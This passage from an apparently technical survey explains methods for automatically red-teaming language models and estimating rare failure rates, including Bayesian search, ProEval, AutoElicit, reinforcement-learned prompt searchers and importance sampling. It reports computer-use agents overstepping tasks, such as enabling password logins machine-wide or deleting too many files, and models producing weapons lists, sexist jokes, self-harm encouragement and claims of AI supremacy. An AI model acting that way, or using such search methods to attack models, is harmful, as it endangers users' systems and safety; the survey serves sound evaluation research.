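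Ordinary expected improvement estimates how far a new reply will exceed the score of the most offensive reply so far. Lee and colleagues wanted many hits, so they cap the earlier scores at 0 when they calculate the best so far. A reply can then count as an improvement without being the most offensive yet. They also subtract a penalty for messages whose wording overlaps with earlier hits.

A Gaussian process gets slower as results accumulate, because inverting the matrix K takes time proportional to the cube of its size. Ten times as many results take about 1,000 times as much computation. BRT limits the computation by fitting its model to a varied subset of the results.

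One version of BRT chooses only from the pool, while another can also replace a few words in each message. The main target was BlenderBot-3B, an older chatbot. The table shows the percentage of 20,000 tests that were hits. The versions in the last two columns also received a classifier's rating of how offensive each user message was.

| Source of the messages | Random | BRT | Most offensive messages first | BRT with offensiveness ratings | The same, with edits |
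|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by the model Bloom | 0.8 | 10.3 | 7.8 | 12.4 | 41.2 |
| Written by the model OPT-66B | 4.2 | 11.4 | 41.5 | 52.5 | 72.3 |
| ConvAI2 (small talk) | 1.1 | 4.3 | 4.8 | 4.8 | 45.0 |
| Empathetic Dialogues | 2.8 | 7.0 | 6.5 | 7.2 | 40.2 |
| Bot Adversarial Dialogue | 25.2 | 50.2 | 57.2 | 57.5 | 66.4 |

BRT found between 2 and 13 times as many hits as random sampling. But sorting the messages by offensiveness, without learning from any replies, did nearly as well as the matching version of BRT on three of the five pools. Much of the gain over random sampling on those three pools arose because rude messages tend to get rude replies. Learning added more on the other two. It also helped when Lee and colleagues removed the offensive messages from the Bloom pool, leaving failures that are harder to anticipate. The hit rate was then 0.6% for random sampling, 3.1% for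 sorting and 6.4% for BRT.

The pool also limited what any selection rule could achieve. ConvAI2 has 116,000 messages, and at the random hit rate of 1.1%, about 1,300 of them would trigger an offensive reply. BRT found roughly 960. A perfect search would have found all 1,300, which is 6.4% of 20,000 tests. Editing the messages removes this limit, which helps explain the rise in the hit rate to 45%. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that edits can also exploit the classifier's mistakes, so some of the extra hits may be false.

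Later systems often apply the same learning to broad strategies instead of individual messages. *Red-Bandit* (Ziakas, Loo and colleagues, 2025) uses reinforcement learning to train several prompt writers, each for one style of attack, such as slang or manipulation. As results come in, a bandit algorithm (a rule for dividing tests between options, like UCB) gives more tests to the styles that work on the target. *REPRO* (2026) uses a Bayesian optimiser to learn which strategies succeed against each family of models. Its rankings show where a model is weak but, according to the paper, can't show which training choice caused the weakness. A searcher needs far fewer tests to learn about a few dozen strategies than about a million messages, but it can't tell which messages within a strategy are dangerous.

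### ProEval: starting from other models' results

A Gaussian process with an uninformative prior needs test results to estimate which inputs are hard. Other models have often already answered the same questions, and *ProEval* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind project released in April, uses their results to build the prior.

For each question, the prior mean is the share of earlier models that failed it. The covariance between two questions shows whether the same models tended to fail both. If models that failed question 12 usually also failed question 80, the target failing question 12 raises its predicted failure rate on question 80. When the questions have no earlier results, ProEval can use text embeddings instead.

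The framework has two parts. One estimates the target's average score and the other looks for failures.

To estimate the average, ProEval uses Bayesian quadrature, which treats the unknown average as a quantity with its own probability distribution. For a pool of M questions, the estimate and its variance are

estimate = (1/M) × Σ μ_t(x_j)

variance = (1/M²) × Σ Σ k_t(x_i, x_j)

where k_t is the covariance that remains after t tests. LURE averages the results of the tests with weights, but Bayesian quadrature averages the predictions for every question, tested or not. ProEval chooses the question that would reduce the variance most. The reduction is

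c(x)² / (σ_t²(x) + σ²)

where c(x) is the average covariance between question x and the whole pool, and σ² is the noise variance. A question whose result bears on many others will beat an isolated one, even if the isolated one is almost certain to fail. For a Gaussian process with a fixed kernel, this choice also maximises the expected information gain about the average, a goal that *Bayesian Optimal Design of Experiments For Inferring The Statistical Expectation* (2018) had already studied for other expensive functions.

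The variance doesn't depend on the target's answers, so once the prior is set, ProEval can choose all these questions before the target answers any of them. This part of ProEval in effect designs a good fixed test set. Only the part that looks for failures needs feedback from the target.

### How much the estimates improve

Huang and colleagues tested ProEval with 16 models and nine datasets covering mathematics, reasoning, law and safety ratings. Their main target was Gemini 2.5 Flash. ProEval needed 8 to 65 times fewer samples than the alternatives to bring the error within 1 percentage point.

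That figure comes from one target and four of the datasets. It also counts samples only until the error first falls to 1 point, so an estimate that passes close to the right answer by luck gets full credit. A tester who doesn't know the right answer couldn't tell when to stop. Comparing errors after a fixed number of tests avoids this problem. With a budget of 1% of each dataset, or 7 to 20 questions, the average errors over the nine datasets work out as follows:

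| Method | Average error |
|---|---|
| Random sampling | 6.7 points |
| ProEval's prior, with random questions | 2.7 points |
| ProEval's prior, with chosen questions | 1.5 points |

Most of the improvement came from using the other models' results, and choosing the questions carefully reduced the remaining error by a little under half. The last row is less certain than the others because ProEval chooses questions deterministically, which gives only one error value per dataset, while the other rows average five runs.

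ProEval's dependence on other models is also its main weakness. Gemma 3 12B failed in ways that the other models' results didn't predict, and ProEval's estimate on the maths dataset GSM8K was off by 29.8 points, compared with 6.3 for random sampling. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, ProEval did worse than random sampling on four of seven datasets. In a separate test on GSM8K, building the prior from a badly matched pair of models produced up to 100 times as much error as building it from a well-matched pair.

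ProEval tries to prevent this by grouping models that make similar mistakes and using only the target's group. If the group has fewer than three other models, it gives no estimate. This happened in 17 of 78 trials (22%). The average error over the remaining trials was 2.7 points, compared with 3.9 when ProEval gave an estimate in every trial. But using every other model, without grouping, also gave an estimate in every trial and had an average error of only 2.8 points. Grouping had a slightly better median error (1.1 points against 1.3), so it seems to help more in typical cases than in bad ones.

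New benchmarks are harder because no model has answered their questions yet. Using raw text embeddings in place of earlier results, ProEval beat random sampling on six of the nine datasets and lost on three. On DICES, a set of conversations with human safety ratings, its error was 26 points, compared with 10 for random sampling. The choice of embedding model also affected the error, which ranged from 4.3 to 9.0 points in a small comparison on the reasoning dataset StrategyQA.

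Huang and colleagues prove that their estimate is unbiased and that its error has an upper limit, assuming that the target's scores come from the same distribution as the source models' scores. The limit is informative only when there are more source models than questions. The experiments had at most 15 source models for at least 700 questions, though a company with thousands of saved versions of its own models might meet that condition.

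A tester looking for unexpected behaviour should be especially wary of the first assumption. When OpenAI's models began to mention goblins, a prior built from earlier models would probably have put the rate of these mentions near zero with high confidence, and a few dozen tests might not have corrected that estimate.

### How ProEval looks for failures

To find failures, ProEval gives each candidate a value of

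α(x) = σ_t²(x) if μ_t(x) + β × σ_t(x) ≥ λ, and 0 otherwise

where λ is the threshold for a failure and β sets how generous to be towards uncertain candidates. It first rules out inputs that are unlikely to fail, then tests the most uncertain of the rest. Huang and colleagues call this superlevel-set sampling, because the inputs above a threshold form a superlevel set. With λ = 0.5 and β = 1, the three prompts from earlier get these values:

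| Prompt | Predicted score | Prediction plus one standard deviation | Value of testing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 ± 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.01 |
| B | 0.5 ± 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.09 |
| C | 0.2 ± 0.2 | 0.4 | 0 |

ProEval tests B, even though A is almost certain to be a failure. Either result on B would change the predictions for similar prompts, while a failure on A would mostly confirm what the surrogate already predicts. However, about half of such tests will find no failure. Testing B also reduces the uncertainty about B, so ProEval could well test A next.

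This rule can only choose from an existing pool. To get questions outside the pool, ProEval shows a language model a few of the highest-ranked questions and asks for a new, harder one with the same kind of difficulty. The new questions tend to copy the subject as well, so examples about counting apples lead to more questions about counting apples. Another version therefore uses UCB to pick a topic separately, then asks the language model to apply the difficult pattern to that topic.

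The table shows the percentage of questions that Gemini 2.5 Flash got wrong. Each run had 100 questions, and Gemini 3 Pro wrote the new questions. The ProEval rows use raw text embeddings.

| Source of the questions | StrategyQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Existing pool, chosen at random | 17.3 | 7.0 |
| Existing pool, chosen by ProEval | 48.0 | 30.0 |
| New, with no guidance | 30.3 | 7.3 |
| New, from random examples | 22.3 | 6.3 |
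| New, from ProEval's examples | 40.3 | 27.7 |
| New, from ProEval's examples and topics | 26.0 | 31.3 |

The most useful comparison is between random examples and ProEval's, because the language model gets the same kind of request in both cases. On the maths questions, using ProEval's examples instead of random ones raised the failure rate from 6.3% to 27.7%. A general instruction to write something similar to a sample question did not raise the failure rate by itself.

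The results for StrategyQA are weaker. Questions from a language model with no guidance had a failure rate of 30.3%. Topic guidance lowered this to 26.0%, and topic guidance with embeddings tuned on earlier results raised it only slightly, to 33.0%. Topics made the failures more varied, with a diversity score of 0.74 out of 1, compared with 0.64 for unguided questions, so a tester might still prefer them. The weak result also seems specific to one pairing of models. Topic guidance raised the failure rate from 15.1% to 41.5% when GPT-5 wrote the questions, and from 5.1% to 17.2% when GPT-5 was the target. Huang and colleagues report that, overall, their method's failure rate is about 2 to 5 times that of other ways of generating questions.

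Some of these failures may be faults in the questions. The language model that writes a question also supplies the answer treated as correct, so the search can exploit that model's mistakes or unclear wording. One published failure involves a question about dividing the remaining jelly beans equally between two bowls. There are 85 left, so each bowl would get 42.5.

To check for this, four of the researchers solved 80 of the generated questions. Gemini 3 Pro had answered 72 of them correctly. On five of the other eight, the target had given the same wrong answer as Gemini, so the scoring had missed five failures. It had wrongly counted at most one correct answer as a failure. Huang and colleagues conclude that their reported rates are a lower bound. Eight questions are limited evidence for that, but the check does suggest that Gemini's mistakes didn't create most of the failures.

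All these failures were fairly common, since random questions from the pool produced a failure in one of every 6 to 14 tests. ProEval's prior could help with a rarer behaviour if earlier models had already shown it on some of the same inputs. If none had, ProEval would have the same problem as any surrogate fitted only to zeros, and no candidate would reach the threshold.

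## Searching for prompts with language models

In ProEval, a language model wrote new questions, but a surrogate chose the examples for it to imitate. A language model can also run the whole search by writing the inputs, reading the results and deciding what to try next. It can change a prompt's subject, tone or level of detail and still produce something a person might write, which is hard to do with gradient ascent.

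These searchers differ mainly in how they use the results. The simplest just keep the prompts that succeed. Others rewrite the latest prompt, evolve new prompts from old ones, or update their own weights.

### Generate and filter

An early example is *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022). One language model wrote test questions, a chatbot answered them, and a classifier picked out the harmful answers. The team found tens of thousands of failures this way. Besides making offensive replies, the chatbot leaked memorised training data and gave users real phone numbers and email addresses to contact.

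In this basic loop, the classifier selects which tests to keep, but its output doesn't affect the next question, so the searcher has no reward to maximise. The method samples at random from whatever the searcher tends to write, and its typical failure is a low hit rate. In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024) tested an untrained searcher given one example. Only about 1% of its prompts led GPT-4 Turbo to produce unsafe content, though they were more varied than those from the other five methods compared.

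Generating and scoring still works well for common behaviours. Gupta and colleagues used Bloom this way to compare 16 models on four behaviours.

### Rewriting after each result

A searcher can instead read the last prompt, the target's response and the judge's score, then write a new version meant to score higher. Its weights stay fixed, so it learns only from the record it reads. This method needs only black-box access and can help after a handful of tests. The reward is the judge's score, sometimes with extra conditions. For instance, *CART* (2026) also instructs its searcher to vary the prompts. *BLOOM-WILT* rewrites inputs but also tilts the target's word probabilities towards the behaviour, so its hits don't come from input search alone.

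*When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (Jones, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applied rewriting to computer-use agents, models that operate a computer's desktop and applications. The aim was to find harm that arises from ordinary instructions, with no attacker involved. In one case, an agent that was supposed to set up a single restricted account turned on password logins for the whole machine, which made every account easier to break into.

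AutoElicit has two stages. The first starts from an ordinary task in OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop work. A language model proposes a harm that could plausibly happen during the task, along with a small change to the instruction that would make the harm more likely. Three judge models score each proposal, and the language model revises the weak ones. This stage produced 361 starting points from 66 tasks and cost a few hundred dollars.

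In the second stage, the agent carries out the instruction. One model summarises what the agent did and another judges whether the agent caused harm. If it didn't, the searcher reads the analysis and rewrites the instruction, for up to ten rounds. Before each run, the new wording must pass a check that it resembles a real request, has a safe interpretation and doesn't ask for the harm. This check guards against a typical failure of rewriting, in which prompts become more and more explicit about the target behaviour.

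The table shows the share of starting points that led to harm when GPT-5 did the rewriting.

| Agent | Operating-system tasks | Tasks across several applications |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 72.5% | 60.8% |
| Operator | 81.6% | 67.8% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 85.0% | 86.7% |

The Opus figures come from a random sample of 120 starting points. For the other two agents, the team kept only tasks whose original wording had caused no harm in five runs.

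Between 69% and 86% of the successes needed at least one rewrite based on what the agent had done. That suggests feedback matters, but some of those successes may be due to repeated tries. A task with a 10% chance of harm on each run would get through five runs without harm 59% of the time. Ten more attempts would then cause harm at least once 65% of the time, even if the rewrites had no effect. Running the first version of each instruction ten times would show how much the rewriting adds. AutoElicit also beat two adaptations of an earlier method by a wide margin.

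When three researchers checked harms that the judge had reported, they upheld 79.5% of them. Agreement was lower on a set of 30 operating-system starting points chosen for severity, where the judge reported harm from Claude 4.5 Opus in 93.3% and people confirmed it in 56.7%. Many of the harms that the judge reported followed a pattern, such as an agent deleting too much after a vague request to clean up files. When the team gave 117 human-verified instructions to seven other agents, three times each, between 35% and 54% of the instructions caused harm at least once.

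### Evolving a population of prompts

Rewriting usually follows one prompt at a time, so the result depends heavily on where the search starts. An evolutionary search instead keeps a population of prompts, as XDream did with images. A language model alters or combines the prompts that the judge scores highest to make the next generation. A typical failure is that the descendants of one early successful prompt take over the population.

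Quality-diversity search prevents this by dividing the population into cells. A tester might set up a grid with a row for each type of harm and a column for each style of prompt. Each cell holds the highest-scoring prompt of its kind so far. The search then repeats these steps:

1. Pick a prompt from the grid.
2. Ask a language model to adapt it to another cell.
3. Run the new prompt and score the response.
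4. Replace the prompt in that cell if the new one scores higher.

The search sorts prompts by kind into a grid and compares each one only with others in its cell, so a mild hit in an unusual cell survives even if a hundred prompts elsewhere score higher. Rainbow Teaming applied this approach to language models in 2024. Beutel and colleagues point out that defining the kinds of variety in advance takes more work. The search also doesn't reward variety that the grid doesn't describe.

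Even with a grid, the successful prompts can be very similar. *PersonaTeaming* (2025) found that in RainbowPlus, a later system of this type, the most frequent keywords in successful prompts mostly came from one style, historical scenarios. *PersonaTeaming* instead has a language model invent a character suited to each prompt, then rewrite the prompt from that character's point of view. When the characters were expert red teamers, 16% of prompts succeeded, compared with about 11% for RainbowPlus, and the prompts were more varied on all three measures. Using ordinary users as characters also made the prompts more varied, but fewer succeeded than with RainbowPlus. The lower success rate may be a result of making the prompts more realistic, and a developer interested in everyday use might accept it. In the best case, adding characters raised the success rate by 144.1% over RainbowPlus without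 reducing variety.

### Training the searcher by reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the results change the searcher's weights, making prompts like the successful ones more likely. Many recent searchers use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares prompts written for the same goal. Each prompt's advantage is

A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

where r is its reward, and the mean and standard deviation are those of the group. If 2 of 16 prompts are hits, each hit has an advantage of 2.65 and each miss has one of −0.38. Training makes the hits more likely and the misses slightly less so.

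If all 16 prompts in a group fail to trigger the behaviour, every advantage is zero and the searcher learns nothing from the group. If each prompt has a 1-in-10,000 chance of success, this happens to 99.8% of groups. The usual failures of reinforcement learning are therefore learning nothing at the start and, once it begins to work, repeating whatever succeeded.

Transluce's investigator agents deal with the first failure in two ways. Li and colleagues begin with a reverse model, trained to predict a prompt from the response it led to. Given a target response y, the model proposes prompts x that might have produced it, so the search starts close to promising inputs. Reinforcement learning then trains the model to propose prompts with a higher log p(y | x), the score for string elicitation. A further stage, based on the Frank–Wolfe optimisation algorithm, repeats the training to find new kinds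 of prompt. The agents elicited 100% of AdvBench's harmful behaviours, and elicited hallucinations 85% of the time.

That score covers only one exact wording of a behaviour. In 2025, Transluce proposed a smoother score, the propensity bound (PRBO), for behaviours defined by a rubric. According to the summary on *3b1b Talent*, where the mathematics channel 3Blue1Brown profiles employers, PRBO is a lower bound on how often and how much a model's responses meet criteria written in ordinary language.

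Such a bound follows from a standard derivation. Let s(y) be the judge's score for response y, from 0 to 1. The propensity of a prompt x is the average score over the target's responses:

P(x) = Σ_y p(y | x) × s(y)

With a yes/no judge, this is the elicitation probability. Instead of sampling from the target, the tester samples from a second model q that shows the behaviour readily. Dividing by q corrects for sampling those responses too often:

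P(x) = E_q[p(y | x) × s(y) / q(y | x)]

The logarithm of an average is never less than the average of the logarithms, a fact known as Jensen's inequality. Taking logarithms therefore gives

log P(x) ≥ E_q[log s(y) + log p(y | x) − log q(y | x)]

The right-hand side is a graded score that the searcher can maximise. It rises when the target becomes more likely to give responses the judge scores highly, even if the target has never given one in testing.

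If a prompt has an elicitation probability of one in a million and q samples the hits in exactly the right proportions, the score is ln(0.000001), or −13.8. A rewording that raises the probability to one in 100,000 scores −11.5. A thousand ordinary samples from either prompt would almost certainly contain no hits, so the searcher would see no difference between the two prompts.

The two sides are equal only when q(y | x) is proportional to p(y | x) × s(y). Otherwise, the score understates the propensity. If the target had two equally likely ways of showing the behaviour and q produced only one of them, the score would correspond to half the true probability. A high score is therefore good evidence of a high propensity if the judge is right, but a low score might just mean that q imitates the target badly. The calculation also needs the target's word probabilities, which are available for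 open-weight models.

Transluce used its bound to train searchers against Llama 3.1 and 4, Qwen 2.5 and DeepSeek-V3. The searchers found ordinary-seeming prompts that led models to encourage self-harm, a kind of behaviour that Chowdhury and colleagues later included in WeirdChat.

### Searching over kinds of query

A prompt can seem ordinary and still be very unlikely to occur in real use. The natural question in an earlier example had a probability of 10^−40, so its expected number of appearances in a billion queries is 10^−31. If the behaviour it triggers depends on the exact wording, users will almost certainly never encounter that behaviour.

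Rahn, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character*, therefore search for categories of query, in work for the Anthropic Fellows Program. A category is a description such as "The query is in Chinese. The query asks about family roles." Any new query that fits the description counts, however the user words it. In N queries, the expected number of violations from category c is

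N × P(query is in c) × P(violation | query is in c)

If one query in a million fits a category and 20% of those queries lead to a violation, a billion queries will produce about 200 violations. Adding detail to the category may raise the violation rate, but it reduces the share of queries that fit. For example, if four independent attributes each fit a tenth of queries, only 1 in 10,000 queries will fit all four. A very specific category can therefore be almost as unlikely to recur as a single prompt.

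To keep the search close to real use, the team collected 1.4 million public user queries and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet describe each with ten attributes, such as its topic, tone and format. They used the results to train two small models. A category generator writes categories like those in the data, and a query generator writes queries that fit a given category.

They also trained a reward model for each of 12 principles taken from an earlier constitution for Claude, such as not being sexist and not encouraging illegal behaviour. A category's score is the average reward of the target's responses to 16 queries. They trained the reward models on comparisons between pairs of responses, so the scores are relative. If one response scores 5 points more than another, the reward model assigns a 99.3% probability to the higher-scoring response being the worse violation, but a score of zero has no special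 meaning.

The team searched with two algorithms:

- **Category-level reinforcement learning (CRL)** trains the category generator to write categories that score highly. The query generator never changes, which helps to keep the queries natural and varied. Rewarding a category for its worst response led to higher average scores than rewarding the average itself, perhaps because averaging hides a rare violation.
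- **Query-category iteration (QCI)** changes no weights. It keeps the five highest-scoring queries and asks Claude 3.7 Sonnet what they have in common, and the answer becomes the new category. It then tries queries that have only some of those attributes, plus queries from random categories, and updates the top five.

The partial matches in QCI help show which attributes matter. Suppose the category is a numbered list of prison survival tools with brief descriptions. If a numbered list of tax deductions with brief descriptions scores low, the format alone isn't enough for a high score. QCI quickly settles on the area where it starts, so the team ran 15 searches in parallel and took the best result.

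The baseline drew categories at random from the category generator, which roughly simulates real use. Each method could send up to 102,400 queries to the target, and the team ran each method three times. The table shows the score of the best category found, averaged over four targets: Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 30B and GPT-4.1 Mini.

| Principle | Random sampling | CRL | QCI |
|---|---|---|---|
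| Not advocating AI supremacy | 1.9 | 11.1 | 10.3 |
| Not encouraging illegal behaviour | −2.2 | 2.4 | 1.3 |
| Not discriminating by religion | −1.4 | 3.0 | 3.7 |

Both algorithms beat random sampling for every target and principle in the table, and for all twelve principles on Llama. CRL did better in seven of the twelve direct comparisons and QCI did better in five, including all four on religion. QCI improved faster when few queries were available.

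These comparisons include queries that openly ask for bad behaviour. The highest-scoring categories often described users trying to manipulate the model, which Rahn and colleagues found less interesting than failures on innocent questions. They therefore added a filter that gives the lowest reward to queries that ask for the behaviour too directly. Their most surprising examples came from filtered searches, but the comparison with random sampling used the unfiltered score, so it doesn't show how much faster the search finds failures on innocent questions. The average scores also can't be used as violation rates in the formula above.

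The filtered searches covered three more models, all versions of Claude. The results included these:

- GPT-4.1 Mini often listed improvised weapons and lockpicks when asked for prison survival tools, although one reply in the same category suggested mental resilience.
- Claude 3.5 Haiku, asked in Russian for the drawbacks of Paris, often complained of "aggressive migrants".
- Claude Sonnet 4 produced sexist jokes when asked for funny names for women's courses.
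- Claude Opus 4.1 often suggested serious crimes, such as insurance fraud, when asked for business ideas in the grey market for cars, which is unofficial but legal.
- Llama 3.1 8B, asked in Chinese for a timeline of future technology, often predicted that AI would rule over humanity.

All five categories ask for a list, a timeline or a set number of items. This may be because models run out of safe suggestions when they have to fill a long list, or because list requests are common in the public data. Rahn and colleagues report that a question about future technology is far more likely to produce claims of AI supremacy if it is in Chinese and asks for a sequential list. They suspect that training on separate datasets teaches models accidental links between features like these and a style of answer. A search over single prompts could find the same failures, but it would be harder to tell which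 features caused them.

### Why maximising reward narrows the search

Suppose one kind of prompt succeeds 81% of the time and another 80%. A searcher that always uses the first has an average reward of 0.81, while one that uses both equally has 0.805. Maximising average reward therefore means abandoning the second kind, even though a tester would want to know about both.

One remedy is to add a bonus for randomness equal to α times the entropy of the searcher's choices. The best strategy is then to use each kind of prompt in proportion to exp(r/α), where r is its success rate. The searcher uses the two kinds 52.5% and 47.5% of the time when α = 0.1, and 88% and 12% of the time when α = 0.005.

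Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, measured the narrowing in an experiment published in November. The searcher was Qwen2.5 14B, rewarded only for success, and the target was Phi-4-mini. Each round trained the searcher twice, then trained the target to refuse the prompts that had worked. At each checkpoint, the searcher wrote eight prompts for each of 26 harmful requests. Tava measured diversity as

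diversity retained = Σ_b d_b(now) / Σ_b d_b(start)

where d_b is the average distance between the embeddings of the prompts for request b. After 12 rounds, three runs had retained 63%, 61% and 63% of their initial diversity, a loss of 37% to 39%. Meanwhile, the share of requests for which the first prompt succeeded against the original target rose from 4%, 0% and 0% to 85%, 58% and 77%.

Two of the runs became more diverse before they narrowed, one reaching 166% of its starting diversity, so an early check would have been misleading. Training also shifted away from the kind of request that worked most often at first. Requests to put the content in another form, such as a summary, fell from 65% of the successes before training to 16% at the end, while fictional or hypothetical requests rose from none to 63%.

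Part of the measured loss may be due to longer prompts, which tend to have more similar embeddings. Prompts roughly doubled in length in two runs, and comparing only prompts of similar length reduces the loss to between 28% and 32%. Tava also decided when to stop after seeing interim results, which makes the final figures look more certain than they are. The experiment had no run with a fixed target, so it can't show whether training the two models together made the narrowing worse.

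A novelty reward pays the searcher for prompts that differ from earlier ones. Beutel and colleagues had their searcher make several attempts at each goal and gave the latest prompt a novelty score of

1 − (its similarity to the most similar earlier prompt)

The searcher's reward for a prompt is the success reward multiplied by one minus the prompt's similarity to earlier ones. A prompt with a success reward of 0.9 that exactly repeats an earlier one scores 0, while one with a success reward of 0.6 and a similarity of 0.3 scores 0.42. A length penalty stops the searcher from adding irrelevant text to make its prompts look different. A second version removes the part of each embedding that reflects the goal and compares only style, so changing the topic doesn't count as novelty.

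The table shows the results against GPT-4 Turbo. The diversity columns give average distances between embeddings, so higher values mean more varied prompts.

| Training | Success rate | Overall diversity | Style diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, one example | 1% | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Reward for success only | 96% | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Curiosity reward | 69% | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Varied goals and examples | 89% | 0.11 | 0.31 |
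| The same, with novelty reward | 86% | 0.15 | 0.38 |
| The same, with style novelty reward | 79% | 0.14 | 0.48 |

Giving the searcher varied goals and examples, and rewarding it for following them, raised diversity from 0.02 to 0.11. The novelty reward added another 0.04 and lowered the success rate only slightly. However, the searcher's prompts were often aimed at getting any harmful response rather than at the assigned goal. When success required the response to meet the specific goal, the success rate was 15% with varied goals alone and 3% with the novelty reward as well. Different-looking prompts therefore don't prove that a search has covered different failures.

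The curiosity reward in the table, which penalises prompts that resemble earlier ones, comes from *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2024). In Beutel's tests, the method's success rate varied greatly between runs, and its prompts looked fairly uniform to human readers. In the original study, the trained searcher repeatedly elicited replies with toxicity scores above 0.5, while human participants elicited none. But one reply that scored 0.99 said only that cats can't be friends with humans, so classifier mistakes may explain some of the searcher's advantage.

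Novelty rewards can also disrupt training. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, an NVIDIA paper from April 2026, Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B to write prompts for many goals. Its success rate rose from 34% to 85% on the goals used in training, and from 21% to 29% on new ones. Adding a diversity reward sometimes improved both diversity and success on new goals, but it made training less stable, and some runs collapsed and produced very poor searchers. When the team read the prompts, they couldn't identify anything new that the diversity reward had contributed.

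Without that reward, the trained searchers' successful prompts were only slightly less diverse than the untrained model's, and more successful searchers tended to be more diverse. This differs from Tava's result, probably in part because Padmakumar's team gave the searcher many combinations of goal, example and approach. Varying the instructions seems to keep a search broad more dependably than rewarding novelty, though no one has compared the two in a controlled experiment. A tester can also run several searches from different starting points and pool the results, which limits the damage if one collapses.

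## Estimating how often a rare behaviour occurs

One of Beutel's searchers succeeded with 86% of its prompts, but that doesn't mean that GPT-4 Turbo gives unsafe replies to 86% of messages. A hit rate is an average over the inputs the searcher chose, while a frequency is an average over the inputs in the reference distribution. Let d(x) be the probability of input x under the reference distribution, q(x) the probability that the searcher proposes it, and e(x) its elicitation probability. Then

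hit rate = Σ q(x) × e(x)

frequency = Σ d(x) × e(x)

Only e(x) appears in both, so the two can differ by any factor. A better searcher also gets a higher hit rate from the same model.

Hit rates on selected prompts can be a poor guide even to whether a behaviour is becoming more common. OpenAI publishes results on Challenging Prompts, which are real user prompts that made earlier models misbehave. Williams and colleagues checked whether changes in these results from one model to the next predicted changes in how often the behaviours occurred in real use. Among behaviours whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the results changed in the same direction as the real rate 54% of the time, which is close to chance.

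The direct way to measure a frequency p is to draw inputs from the reference distribution and count the hits. For a relative error of ε, this takes about

n = 1/(p × ε²)

tests when p is small. Measuring a rate of 1 in 10,000 to within 10% takes about a million tests.

Importance sampling, multilevel splitting and tail extrapolation can all reduce this number. Each also makes an assumption that direct counting does not.

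### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws inputs from q but still estimates the frequency under d. It uses the identity

Σ d(x) × e(x) = Σ q(x) × [d(x)/q(x)] × e(x)

The right-hand side is an average over inputs drawn from q (the proposal), with each hit weighted by d(x)/q(x). The tester runs n inputs from q, adds up the weights of the hits and divides by n. As with LURE, inputs that q over-samples count for less, and the estimate is unbiased if q has a nonzero chance of drawing every input that could produce a hit.

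Suppose 1 in 1,000 user messages concerns a subject that tends to trigger the behaviour. A tester draws half of 1,000 test messages from that subject and half from all the others. The tests on the subject produce 50 hits and the others produce none. Each hit has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, so the estimated frequency is 50 × 0.002/1,000, or 1 in 10,000. The raw hit rate of 5% is 500 times as high. Direct sampling with 1,000 tests would probably have found nothing.

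But this estimate could be badly wrong. Suppose the other messages also trigger the behaviour, at a rate of 1 in 2,000. Because there are so many of them, the true frequency is then about 6 in 10,000. 500 tests on these messages have a 78% chance of producing no hits, which would leave the estimate near 1 in 10,000, about a sixth of the true frequency. If one of the tests does produce a hit, its weight of about 2 raises the estimate to about 21 in 10,000, more than three times the true frequency. The estimate is right on average over many runs, but a single run is unlikely to be close.

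The tester would also get no warning, because the usual standard error, calculated from the 50 hits, would be about 14%. A proposal that rarely samples some of the failures tends to give an estimate that is too low but looks precise.

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, give the proposal that minimises the variance:

q(x) ∝ d(x) × √e(x)

An input that always fails should get ten times as many tests, relative to its normal frequency, as one that fails 1% of the time. In the example, the troublesome subject has an elicitation probability of 10% and the other messages 0.05%, so the subject should get 1.4% of the tests rather than half. The number of tests depends on the square root of the elicitation probability because, as in Neyman allocation, the tester doesn't know which individual tests will fail.

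Many searchers can't use this correction, because it needs both d(x) and q(x). Nobody knows the probability that a user will send a particular message, and the probability that a searcher writes it can depend on everything the searcher has read so far. It's easier to estimate how often users raise a subject, as in the example, than how often they send an exact sentence.

### Vehicles and control agents

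Engineers used importance sampling to test self-driving cars before anyone applied it to chatbots. Crashes are too rare for a car company to wait for enough of them to happen on the road. *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane Change Scenarios* (2016) makes dangerous lane changes more common in simulation, then weights the results to recover the crash rate in ordinary driving.

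O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, applied the idea to a complete driving system on a simulated highway. They first trained models of human drivers on recordings of real traffic, which gave them the reference distribution. To find a good proposal they used the cross-entropy method:

1. Simulate traffic from the current proposal.
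2. Measure how close each run came to a collision, using the shortest time to collision.
3. Take the most dangerous runs, usually between 1% and 20% of the total.
4. Adjust the proposal to make runs like these more likely, and repeat.

The final proposal produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as direct sampling. The team notes that the resulting probability is meaningful only to the extent that the traffic model is right.

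Uesato and colleagues' tests recorded only whether the agent failed, not a graded score like the time to collision. They studied a simulated racing car, which failed if it hit a wall, and a simulated humanoid, which failed if it fell over. The humanoid trained for 300,000 episodes, after which it fell about once in every 110,000. Running it for another 300,000 episodes would therefore produce about three falls, far too few to learn from.

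The team instead learned from the many failures of earlier versions of the agent during training. They trained a network f(x) to predict the chance of failure from the starting conditions x, such as the shape of the track. To find a failure, they drew many starting conditions, ran the agent on the one with the highest predicted chance of failure, and repeated this until the agent failed. The table gives the medians for five agents of each type.

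| Agent | Runs to first failure, at random | Runs to first failure, with predictor | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing car | 1,000 | 5 | 198 times |
| Humanoid | 110,000 | 33 | 3,100 times |

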